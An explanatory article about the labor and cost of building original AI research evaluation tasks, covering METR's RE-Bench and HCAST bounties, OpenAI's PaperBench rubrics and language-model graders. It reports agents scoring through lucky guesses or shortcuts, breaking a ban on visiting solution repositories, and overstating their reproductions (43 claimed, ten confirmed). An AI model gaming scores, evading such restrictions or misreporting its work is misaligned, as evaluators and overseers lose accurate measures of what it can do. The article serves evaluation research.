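# The expert labor and cost of building original AI research tasks

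## What an original machine learning research task is made of

To test whether an AI system can do machine learning research, evaluators give it a research problem and a computer with the code and data it needs, then score the result. A good score means little if a solution is already on the internet, because the system may have learned it in training. Evaluators therefore write new problems, which requires expert time, paid human test-takers and computing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has built several collections of these problems, and OpenAI and university groups have built others.

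The results can inform decisions about safety. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built *PaperBench* at OpenAI and proposed it as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worried that systems able to replicate frontier research, and then improve on it, could advance the field faster than anyone can assess the risks. How much such a collection can reveal depends on the number and difficulty of its problems, and both depend on what a problem costs to make.

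A *task* is a self-contained piece of research or engineering work, with instructions, starting materials and a way of scoring the result. A *suite* is a set of tasks whose scores evaluators report together. An *original* task is one written for the evaluation that had no public solution when evaluators first used it.

### One task, part by part

RE-Bench, a METR suite of research engineering problems, includes a task named Scaling Law Experiment. It concerns how to choose a language model's size and number of training steps when the total amount of computation is fixed. A network with a larger "hidden size" (roughly, the width of its internal layers) can learn more, but each training step takes more computation, so the network can be trained for fewer steps. The best combination lies somewhere between a small network trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly.

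The instructions set the problem, which is to predict the best combination of hidden size and training steps for a model trained with 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, while experimenting only with runs of less than 10¹⁶ (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). The target is more than fifty times larger than any run the solver may try. A sensible researcher would train small models at several budgets, find the best hidden size at each, fit a curve and extend it to the target. This is a research task and more than a puzzle because companies face the same problem before an expensive training run.

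A task also includes starting materials, which in METR's tasks are typically code, data and documentation. RE-Bench adds a starting implementation that the solver is supposed to improve.

The scoring function is a program that turns a submission into a number without human judgment. Here it adds two quantities. One is the loss that the submitted combination achieves on a standard collection of web text (loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The other is the error in the solver's own forecast of that loss. Taking the error as a plain difference, with $L$ for the loss and $\hat{L}$ for the forecast, the raw score is

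$$L + |\hat{L} - L|.$$

In an invented example, one solver forecasts a loss of 3.6 and reaches 3.4, while another forecasts 3.5 and reaches exactly that. The first scores 3.6 and the second 3.5, so the second wins with a slightly worse model. The forecast is meant to reward solvers who understand how loss changes with scale.

A raw score of 3.5 means nothing to an outsider, and this is one reason why the builders also write a reference solution, their own demonstration that the task can be done. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains the scale: the starting implementation marks 0, and a solution on which an expert spent much longer than eight hours marks 1. In the simplest rescaling of this kind,

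$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{reference score} - \text{starting score}}.$$

If the starting implementation scored 4.0 and the reference scored 3.0, a raw score of 3.5 would be normalized to 0.5, because it achieves half of the expert's improvement.

The last part is the human baseline, a recorded attempt by a qualified person under conditions like those given to the AI. For RE-Bench, METR had 61 machine learning experts work in nearly the same computing environment as the models. It told them to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight. They averaged 0.64 after eight hours. Kwa and colleagues count an AI system as succeeding at a RE-Bench task if it matches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on it. The experts could use AI tools, so this threshold may be higher than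 unaided people would have set.

A task with all these parts can still reward luck. When METR tested DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, it dropped Scaling Law Experiment because models often did well on it by picking lucky numbers. METR's procedure made this more likely, because it gave DeepSeek-V3 many half-hour rollouts (complete attempts by an AI agent) at a task and kept the best, so an eight-hour budget meant sixteen tries. For example, if a blind guess had a one-in-ten chance of landing near the best combination, the chance that at least one of sixteen independent guesses would succeed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. Most of the other RE-Bench tasks require working code or a trained model, which is much harder to produce by accident than a few good numbers.

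### Why a public solution spoils the measurement

A system that has seen a solution in training can score well by recall, and the score alone does not distinguish recall from research. Evaluators can check for recall on short exam questions. To test whether DeepSeek-V3 had memorized GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, METR had another model reword the questions and obtained 18 that the GPQA team had never published. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals and around 10 percent better on the unpublished ones, so memorization is unlikely to explain its GPQA score.

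This check is poorly suited to research tasks. Rewording the Scaling Law Experiment would not change the right answer or the method for finding it. Creating an unpublished equivalent would mean building a second research task, which would cost as much as the first.

An agent with internet access can also look the solution up. Starace and colleagues forbade agents to visit the code repositories of the papers they were replicating, then searched the logs for violations. They found 10 in 646 runs and set those scores to zero. Establishing that violations were this rare took a blacklist for every paper, a monitoring program and manual review.

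METR labels each task in HCAST, its largest suite, with one of four privacy levels. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* sets them out:

| Privacy level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully private | Only METR has seen and used the task |
| Public problem | The problem is online somewhere, but the solution is not |
| Public solution | Both the problem and the solution are online |
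| Easy to memorize | The solution is online and looks especially easy for a language model to memorize |

Only tasks in the first two rows can count as original. RE-Bench belongs in the second row because METR published the problems and keeps the solutions in compressed files, so that programs collecting web text for training are less likely to pick them up.

The labels reflect only what METR knows. The contributor, whose single task is labeled "fully private", pointed out that METR would have had little chance of finding out if the task's writer had reused the idea elsewhere, or if someone had then posted a summary of the solution. The only firm guarantee is that no model can have trained on a task written after the model was built. Any leaks therefore favor newer models over older ones and exaggerate progress. In a reply on the same page, one of the METR researchers behind the time-horizon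 paper said that 32 of the 170 tasks in the whole analysis were fully private HCAST tasks. The researcher would have liked 170 high-quality private tasks, but there had not been time to build them.

Keeping tasks secret also takes continuing effort. METR's guide for outside task writers included instructions to post nothing about their tasks on the public web, keep shared files private, and avoid AI assistants whose makers might train on the conversation. Running an evaluation can also expose a task, because the model being tested has to receive it. METR ran DeepSeek-V3 on another company's servers to keep its tasks out of DeepSeek's training data.

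### Four suites

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended tasks, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours. Besides the scaling-law problem, they include writing fast code for a graphics processor, repairing a language model with scrambled word representations, and turning the small model GPT-2 into a useful chatbot. The benchmark compares AI agents with human experts at the kind of engineering that AI research requires.

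HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers a broader range of tasks, and most of them are easier. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, which take people from about a minute to 30 hours to complete. METR tried to make the tasks realistic rather than as difficult as possible, and expected people with a few years of professional experience to solve most of them.

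The 66 tasks in SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) are the shortest, each taking a person between one and 30 seconds. One task is to choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and another is to complete a single word of code. METR wrote them because models from before 2023 failed every task in the other two suites, so they could not be placed on the same scale as later models.

OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. For each one, the agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, then has to write all the code and rerun the experiments, which would take a human expert at least several days. Because no simple program can score such broad work, a language model grades each submission against a rubric, which is a weighted tree of requirements.

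PaperBench is only partly original. The replication exercise and the rubrics were new, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the authors' code is online for almost all the papers. That code is often incomplete and never in the format PaperBench requires, and in 2025 they thought the papers were too recent to have affected the models then available. They expected contamination to become a bigger problem with later models, and anyone using the suite now has to account for it. PaperBench is still useful for studying cost because the OpenAI team described the labor behind it, including the weeks of work that went into each rubric, and few builders publish anything comparable.

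### Time horizon

The three METR suites together make up the 170 tasks behind a measure called the time horizon: the human completion time of tasks at which an AI system is predicted to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly from successful human baselines. They then run an AI agent on every task and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

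$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$, so if $\beta$ were 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at a four-hour task one time in three and at a one-hour task two times in three.

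METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often misread as the length of time an AI system can work unattended, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

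To measure a time horizon, evaluators need plenty of tasks near that length, including some that the system fails. As systems improve, the tasks have to get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. A month later, METR (2026) described the new version as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could already do almost everything in it. By May, METR's public results carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) still used the suite to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

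Longer tasks cost more in nearly every respect. An expert has to think of the problem, prepare the materials and solve it well enough to set a reference point for scoring. Attempts then have to be graded with a scoring function or a rubric. People have to be paid to attempt the task, and each attempt at an eight-hour task takes a working day. Both people and AI agents need compute, often on expensive graphics processors. Tasks also need revision after the suite is in use. In preparing the 2026 version, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, a scoring function had errors, or an agent could easily earn a high score without doing the work.

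## Designing the task and writing a reference solution

From December 2023 to November 2024, METR paid people outside the organization to write tasks for its suite. Its guide for them describes how to choose an idea, write a specification, implement the task, arrange a quality-assurance run and write documentation. In the quality-assurance run, a person attempts the task to find faults before METR uses it. The guide covers cybersecurity, general software and machine learning, and its machine learning examples include replicating a research paper.

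### Choosing an idea

According to METR's *Desiderata*, the part of the guide about ideas, the ideal task takes a professional six to eight hours. METR did not want tasks much longer than ten hours and set an absolute limit of about 40 hours. Its original call for tasks, *Bounty*, had asked for some tasks of more than 20 hours and treated longer tasks as generally better.

Very broad projects take too long to test and give little information about what an agent can do. If an agent can do 95 of a project's 100 parts but gets stuck near the beginning, it fails the whole project. A small improvement that gets it past the obstacle then looks like a large one. METR therefore wanted at most one large, hard step per task and asked writers to split a long task that fell naturally into two.

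Many ideas fail for other reasons, and the guide pairs bad ideas with better ones. Five of the pairs are:

| First idea | Problem | Better idea |
|---|---|---|
| Write an interpreter for the Python programming language | Python's own code is public, so models have probably trained on it | Write an interpreter for a new and obscure language |
| Train a language model with 10 billion parameters from scratch | The computing is expensive and complicated | Adapt an existing model of that size to run on consumer hardware |
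| Train a classifier and submit its predictions | The agent could make the predictions itself | Submit the classifier, which the scoring function runs on hidden data |
| Have the agent improve its own supporting software | Every agent would face a different task | Have it improve the software of a second agent, the same one each time |
| Retrain a model that refuses to help with crimes so that it complies | A safety-trained agent will probably refuse | Retrain a model that refuses to talk about math |

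Each replacement tests roughly the same skill as the original, but some take more work to build. For example, someone has to collect the hidden data for the classifier, and someone has to produce a model that refuses to talk about math.

A task can also become trivial later if someone releases a library that solves it with a single command. METR preferred tasks that an agent could do without the live internet, using saved copies of the documentation it needed.

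The hardest judgment in designing a task is probably which difficulties to keep. METR wanted much of the difficulty to come from the ordinary nuisances of technical work, such as messy data and software that won't install, but not from incidental problems, such as confusing instructions or a quirk of the test machine. Task writers need experience of the real work to tell the two apart.

### From specification to documentation

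The author next writes a specification. According to METR's *Specification*, it might include the starting materials, the instructions to the agent, the scoring method, an outline of the steps to a solution, the steps likely to cause trouble, and an estimate of the time and money a person would need. Writing it requires thinking through most of the solution. METR offered comments within a few days and recommended at least one round of them for every task, since a design fault is much easier to fix before anyone has written the code.

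The implementation is a program that prepares a virtual machine, copies in the files, gives the agent its instructions and usually scores the result. METR's *Implementation* also calls for automated tests. A test puts the machine into a known state, submits an answer and checks that the score matches what the author expected. It might submit a wrong or partial answer, or solve the whole task.

Machine learning tasks are more awkward to implement than most. An agent that needs a GPU may have to use a second machine over the network. METR asked writers to avoid this setup if at all possible, because it takes longer to build and some evaluation platforms may not support it. But a lot of machine learning research needs a GPU, so METR was willing to make exceptions for good tasks.

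Authors can save some labor by making variants of a task. A variant that only drops some of the requirements is easier and needs no new trial, but one that starts from half-finished code or has a different goal needs one.

In the quality-assurance run, someone other than the author attempts the task with the same resources as the agent. METR's *Quality Assurance* says the tester should be fairly skilled in the field, with at least a few years of programming experience for a software task, and should know nothing about the solution beyond what is in the instructions. The tester times the work, pausing the timer for breaks and for long computations such as training a model, and notes progress about every half hour. Afterwards, the tester fills in a review of the task.

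METR listed many faults that such a run might uncover. A file might be missing, the scoring function might reject a right answer because of its format, or the task might have a shortcut that the author never noticed. Websites may block a cloud machine as a suspected bot, so a search that is easy at home becomes nearly impossible for the agent. In the original call, METR expected this checking to be "a substantial fraction of the total labor".

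It allowed two exceptions. If a task came from work the author had already completed, such as a homework assignment, the author knew that the instructions were clear and how long the work took, and only had to check the technical setup. If a task was too long to test in full, the tester could read the instructions, describe an approach, work through parts of the task with hints, and guess the total time. The second exception is hard to avoid, but it means that the longest tasks in a suite can have the weakest evidence that they work and only a guess at their length.

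The documentation consists of a short summary, a fuller explanation, and the tester's log and review. It is mostly there to support the checking. METR's *Documentation* calls quality assurance the main difficulty in assessing a submitted task.

### The reference solution

A reference solution proves that a task can be done, anchors the scoring scale, and tests the scoring function. If a correct solution gets a low score, the scoring function is wrong.

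METR's original call required authors to supply step-by-step instructions for completing the task, a record of a successful attempt, and at least five examples of finished work at different levels of quality. For some hard tasks, METR would accept a description or mock-up of a submission, because making five real ones could take too much labor.

Often the only way to get a reference solution to a research task is to do the research. The builders of the Scaling Law Experiment could write down the question without knowing the best hidden size, but finding it requires the same kind of experiments that a solver would run. The builders may even have to do more than the solver. Their scoring function uses the loss that a submitted combination would reach with the full amount of computation, so they have to carry out, or reliably approximate, training runs that the solver isn't allowed to do.

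Each reference solution for RE-Bench cost more than an eight-hour human attempt at the same task, because experts spent much longer on it. For example, if an expert who charges $100 an hour spent 24 hours on a solution, it would cost $2,400, as much as three attempts at the same rate. METR has reason to pay for this, because a hurried reference solution would set the top of the scale too low and make AI systems look better than they are.

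Sometimes a builder can work backwards from the answer. In the RE-Bench task about a model with scrambled word representations, whoever scrambled them can presumably unscramble them. This proves that an answer exists, but not that someone who doesn't know how they were scrambled can find it in eight hours.

David Rein, a METR researcher, described another such case to Daniel Filan in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. The task concerns a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code, and the solver has to find two different inputs that produce the same code. Checking a proposed pair takes a moment, but finding one requires choosing the right published attack on MD5 and adapting it to the modified version. Rein thought that METR had no human baseline for this task and had only estimated how long it would take a person. Grading doesn't require a reference solution,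 but without one the builders would have only their own expertise as grounds for believing the task is possible.

METR's guide suggests saving labor by reusing the tester's finished work as an automated test. The same hours then provide a trial of the instructions, a measurement of how long the task takes and a working solution, although the tester's skill limits the solution's quality.

METR does not say in the guide how many hours a reference solution usually takes. It paid outside writers for the whole task, with no separate price for the solution.

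### What METR paid

METR offered far less for ideas than for finished tasks. In its original call, it offered $20, paid as a one-in-ten chance of $200, for an idea that it went on to develop into a full specification. A specification that METR was excited about earned $200. From February 2024, METR offered three times what it would cost to hire a person to do the finished task, so a task that would take a $100-an-hour engineer ten hours had a base price of $3,000.

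METR later stated the rate as $300 per hour the task would take a professional, so a 20-hour task earned $6,000. It offered a bonus of up to half the base payment for especially good tasks, which could bring the total to $9,000. METR did not count computing time, so if five of the 20 hours were spent waiting for a model to train, the base payment would fall to $4,500. It could also pay less for repeated steps and untested parts of the task.

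The author and the tester had to share the $6,000 bounty. Suppose the tester works for the full 20 hours at $100 an hour. That leaves $4,000 for the author, who earns $200 an hour if the rest of the work takes 20 hours, but only about $67 an hour if it takes 60. The bounty therefore paid people who could build tasks quickly much better than those who struggled with the format.

METR paid out more than $100,000 in all, according to its *Introduction* to the guide. At the base rate, $100,000 buys about 333 hours of tasks, or about 17 tasks of 20 hours each. The tasks cost METR more than this payout, because its staff had to review submissions and sometimes repeat the quality-assurance run, and it later paid other people for baseline runs.

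In November 2024, METR stopped accepting new task specifications and implementations. Its announcement, *Pausing the Bounty*, gave no reason. METR still invited ideas and offered contract work to people who wanted to build tasks. It may have found contractors easier to supervise than strangers sending in finished work, but this is a guess.

### The incentive to overstate length

METR has also paid by effort. Its *Send us example gnarly bugs* offered programmers $60 an hour, with a minimum of $200, for the time they spent putting code with a very tricky bug into METR's format. The bounty instead paid by the length of the finished task, which rewarded the difficult tasks METR particularly wanted but also gave people a reason to exaggerate the length.

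*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* expresses unease about this. The contributor had to recruit and manage the tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor had been honest and trusted the tester, but disliked that the system depended on their honesty. At the base rate, reporting 25 hours instead of 20 would have brought in another $1,500.

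METR had some protection. It made the final estimate of length itself and could do its own quality-assurance run. The half-hourly log, which had to identify the latest saved version of the code, made it harder to invent hours. The lower rate for repeated steps discouraged padding, but none of these measures would have done much about a tester who worked slowly.

The protection was weakest where METR had no other measurement. No one completed a baseline run on the contributor's task, so apart from those failures, METR's main evidence of the task's length was the hours the tester reported. METR's data gives 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard version, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

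The damage that such errors do depends on where they fall. Suppose that METR overstated the length of every task by the same factor $c$. The time-horizon formula depends on the difference between $\log h$ and $\log t$, and

$$\log(ch) - \log(ct) = \log h - \log t,$$

so every agent's measured horizon would be $c$ times too long. The time it takes for horizons to double would stay the same, because the error would affect old and new models equally. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found something similar in METR's real data. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

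An error that affected only the long tasks would be worse. Only recent models can do those tasks, so only they would benefit, and progress would seem to speed up. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), acknowledged this problem, which a colleague had pointed out. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if METR has consistently misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

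The contributor tested for this by repeating METR's analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimates, and the trend hardly changed. This is good evidence that exaggerated lengths did not produce METR's original result, but it may not hold for later results. The contributor suggested that the estimates made little difference because most of those tasks were so hard that no AI system had solved them. Whether a task takes ten hours or 18 matters little if models fail at it, but matters a great deal once they begin to succeed.

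### Why there are so few long tasks

The same contributor doubts that writing tasks is what held METR back. In an online discussion of why the suite had so few long tasks, the contributor said that making a task of about 20 hours was fairly easy and took less than 20 hours. Most of the effort went into meeting METR's format requirements, finding and managing the tester, and worrying about whether the arrangement was honest. The contributor had made similar things as a hobby for five years, and thought many other people could and would do the same for pay.

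METR's staff disagree. Rein told Filan in September 2025 that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of the work, whether METR wrote them from scratch or adapted them from real projects. A METR author wrote in January 2026 that building tasks and collecting baselines were "both super expensive". The team had done the minimum work needed for a sufficiently robust result, and had preferred a few good tasks to many worse ones.

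These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the contributor was counting only one person's hours on one task. The contributor said METR wanted long, complicated puzzles that called for a spreadsheet, which suited someone with years of practice. The count also left out the time METR spent reviewing the finished task and finding people to attempt it. METR never got a reliable figure for how long the task takes.

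The contributor and METR also agree about testing more than their disagreement suggests. The contributor found the tester more trouble than the puzzle, and METR had warned from the start that checking would take much of the labor. METR's expansion of its suite in January 2026 is further evidence. The long tasks it added came from HCAST, and METR had left them out of the original paper. It added them once they had passed its quality checks, so for these tasks at least, having the idea and writing the code was not enough.

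A suite also has to be varied, though no single task author has to worry about that. METR wanted agents to get stuck for different reasons on different tasks. If every task depended on the same skill, one small improvement could let an agent solve all of them at once. Twenty puzzles by the same talented hobbyist might cost little more than 20 times as much as one, but METR would learn much less from them than from 20 unrelated tasks. For this reason, METR said in the original bounty call that it would probably pay no bonus for a task very similar to those it already had.

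Some of the difficulty would remain even if METR had unlimited money. A long task can't just be many short ones in a row. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. It wants long tasks to be more like fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals the next problem. The task also has to be self-contained and scorable by a program. Real work that takes weeks is seldom like this. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that such work often involves other people and changing goals, and that even afterwards people may disagree about whether it was done well. The builder of a very long task has to remove most of these complications while keeping what made the work hard.

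METR's author gave another reason, which applies to short tasks too. If a program can score a task, AI companies can train models on similar tasks, and they do so on a large scale. Models may therefore do better on such tasks than on real work. To completely avoid overestimating the models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies build for training, and the companies have far more money to spend on building them.

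In November 2026, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

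## Building the grading

Evaluators can grade a research task with a scoring function or a rubric, and the choice limits what kind of research they can test. A scoring function is cheap to run repeatedly. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that automatic scoring only works where builders can reduce success to metrics they specify in advance. The function for the Scaling Law Experiment doesn't check whether the solver ran sensible experiments, so lucky guesses could score well.

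A rubric can grade work that can't be reduced to a few numbers, such as the replications in PaperBench (Starace et al.). But an expert has to write down in advance what a good replication contains, and someone has to check every item each time an agent submits its work.

Kirgis and colleagues used expert review instead of rubrics. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results like conference submissions. The authors could judge the work in depth, but such reviews take an expert days, so the team could study only two papers. A rubric takes more work at the start, but a less specialized grader or a language model can then apply it to hundreds of submissions.

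### How OpenAI wrote its rubrics

PaperBench started with the papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had selected for special presentation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first filtered out papers that had no substantial experiment, mainly presented new software, or left out too much detail to replicate. It also removed papers that needed several machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. Another filter removed papers if at least three quarters of their authors had affiliations, such as certain commercial labs, that made collaboration with OpenAI unlikely.

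The team then drew at random from the remaining papers and read them for problems the model had missed. It approached 42 authors to get the 20 it needed. The filters kept the suite affordable but removed much of the research AI companies do, which often needs many machines or a closed model.

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and colleagues reviewed it over several rounds. The team then sent it to one of the paper's authors, who worked with OpenAI under a formal agreement. The author corrected mistakes and answered questions about the methods and results, often over several more rounds, before the final sign-off. The author's clarifications for agents went into an addendum. For some papers, the team wrote a separate addendum of reference information for the grader alone.

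The author's help matters because published papers leave out details and someone has to decide which results are most important. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

They report that the process took multiple weeks per paper, from the first reading to the final sign-off. Each rubric required several full days of an expert's time, and a rubric and its addendum together took many tens of hours on average. These figures are consistent because the weeks are calendar time, including waits for colleagues and the author to reply, while the days and hours are working time.

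Starace and colleagues give no breakdown by person, but an invented one shows how the figures could fit together. If two engineers each spent 15 hours on a draft, reviewers spent ten hours in total, and the author spent another ten, the rubric would take 50 working hours, which could be spread over four weeks. At $100 an hour, it would cost $5,000.

A builder with more money can work on several rubrics at once, so the weeks of waiting need not add up. Finding people to write them is harder. OpenAI had difficulty training others to write rubrics of the quality it wanted. The writer has to understand the paper deeply, and one inaccurate requirement can penalize an agent for correct work. OpenAI also tried using models to write the rubrics, but those available in early 2025 could not do it reliably.

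### From requirements to a score

A PaperBench rubric is a tree, and its top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The writers divided this into smaller requirements and kept dividing until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves, ranging from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another.

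There are three kinds of leaf. Some concern whether the agent wrote correct code for part of the method, some whether that code ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. The grader marks each leaf 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of each requirement one level down and $w_i$ is its weight. The weight reflects how important the requirement is, not how difficult it is to meet.

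Suppose a small rubric has two branches, one for the method with weight 2 and one for the main experiment with weight 3:

| Branch | Leaf | Weight within branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (weight 2) | Code for the model | 1 | 1 |
| Method (weight 2) | Code for the training procedure | 1 | 1 |
| Method (weight 2) | Code for the comparison method | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment (weight 3) | The experiment ran | 1 | 1 |
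| Experiment (weight 3) | The result matches the paper | 2 | 0 |

The method branch scores 2/3 and the experiment branch scores 1/3. The total is (2 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3) / 5, or about 47 percent. The agent passed three of the five leaves but scored less than half because it missed the matching result, which is worth 40 percent of the total.

Averaging within branches also prevents long lists of leaves from dominating the score. In the rubric with 1,963 leaves, 1,815 concern whether the agent's code carried out a particular step, but adding more of these leaves to a branch does not increase the branch's weight.

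A rubric could in principle grade only results, since replicating a paper means matching its results. The leaves for code and execution give partial credit. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent, scored about 35 percent on code, 2 percent on execution and less than 1 percent on results. GPT-4o scored about 8 percent on code and almost nothing on the rest. Results alone would barely have distinguished the two. The extra leaves separated them, but also made the score depend mostly on whether the code looked correct to someone reading it.

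### People and models as graders

OpenAI's early trials showed that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one submission. For its cost comparison, the team assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200. That estimate is probably low, because an average rubric has 416 leaves and 12 hours would allow less than two minutes for each. At 30 hours, the cost would be $3,000.

The team therefore built an automated judge. For each leaf, it gives a language model the paper, the rubric, the requirement and the relevant files from the submission, up to ten if they don't all fit. The model decides whether the submission meets the requirement. Grading a submission with OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $66. At that rate, grading all 646 runs in the study would cost about $43,000, compared with about $775,000 for human graders at $1,200 per run.

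To compare judges, the team used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct. Recall is the share of the requirements the submission really met that the judge passed. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose a submission meets 60 of 100 requirements, and the judge passes 40, 36 of them correctly. The judge's precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.72. Accuracy can mislead when passes are rare. If a submission meets only five of 100 requirements, a judge that marks every requirement as failed is 95 percent accurate, but its F1 is zero because it finds none of the five.

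Starace and colleagues reported these results for different models:

| Grader | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| Human expert | 1 (assumed) | $1,200 (estimated) |

The team chose o3-mini, since o1 cost more than 12 times as much and did hardly any better.

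To calculate the F1 scores, the team needed submissions that people had graded by hand. It built a separate dataset, JudgeEval, from partial replications of five papers. It wrote some from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code, then graded every leaf. With one submission per paper, the grading alone would cost $6,000 at OpenAI's assumed rate.

The judge using o3-mini performed worst on code, where agents earned nearly all their points. Its F1 was 0.72 on code, compared with 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on results.

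How much a judge's errors distort the total score depends on whether they cancel out. Overall, o3-mini disagreed with the human grades on about 17 percent of leaves. In a rubric with 400 equally weighted leaves, independent errors at that rate, equally likely in either direction, would typically move the score by about two percentage points. If every error were an undeserved pass, the score would rise by about 17 points. Builders therefore need to know whether a judge is lenient or strict as well as how often it is wrong.

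### Automated graders in 2026

Grading has become much cheaper since Starace and colleagues released PaperBench in April 2025. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 requirements in all. Their own grader, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, checked every requirement for a total of $9.81, or about 0.4 cents each, compared with about 16 cents each for PaperBench's judge. Research code may be harder to check than spreadsheets and slides, so the saving for machine learning tasks could be smaller.

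Some of the saving comes from better design. PaperBench's judge rereads the paper and files for every leaf, which used about 50 million input tokens (short pieces of text) per submission. The banking grader checks about 50 requirements in one session and reuses what it has already read. Dücker and colleagues also tried a grader that sent the agent's whole record again for each requirement. With GPT-5.4, it cost $189 on a single task, and they stopped the test.

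It is harder to tell whether graders have become more accurate. The banking grader reached an F1 of 0.86 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.89 with GPT-5.4 at identifying requirements that agents had not met. But F1 depends partly on how common unmet requirements are. A grader that marked every requirement as unmet would score 0.50 on the banking tasks and 0.75 on another suite in the same study, so F1 scores from different suites are a poor basis for comparing graders.

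*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent counterpart to PaperBench, uses a single grading guide for all 100 of its tasks instead of a rubric for each paper. In each task, the agent must reproduce one published number from a 2025 machine learning conference paper within a set tolerance. Claude Sonnet 5 then uses the guide to check whether the agent obtained its number by running the experiment. This check is necessary because agents' own reports are unreliable. One model reported 43 successful reproductions, but the grader confirmed only ten of its runs.

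Three people also graded the 396 runs, one person per run, without seeing the AI grades. The AI grader's F1 was 0.82 on whether a run had reproduced the result. This is close to PaperBench's 0.83, but a wrong verdict here changes the outcome of a whole run, while one on a PaperBench leaf usually changes a small part of the score.

Building a task with RECLAIM's approach takes much less work, though the team still checked 200 candidate papers by hand. The approach also tests less of each paper. In 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but missed the target number. Without human reproductions for comparison, the team could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the result varied from run to run.

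Evidence on whether AI graders are lenient is mixed. In tests for *Idea2Plan* (2025), a suite in which models write plans for machine learning research, every AI grader passed more bad answers than it failed good ones. For *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a suite of financial spreadsheet tasks, the builders regraded 303 attempts with a stronger model and found it stricter than the original grader. The gap between two of the agents barely changed, from 11.3 points with the original grader to 11.6 with the stronger one. Changing the grader may therefore shift every score without changing the ranking, so builders who upgrade their grader may have to regrade old submissions before comparing them with new ones.

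Newer models do not always agree more closely with human graders. On *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers replication in the social sciences, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.66, compared with 0.53 for the newer GPT-5. The builders kept GPT-4o as their main grader.

Graders can also be consistent without being right. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a suite of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 responses five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2 percent of requirements. This rules out random variation as a serious problem, but repeated grading can't detect errors that the grader makes every time.

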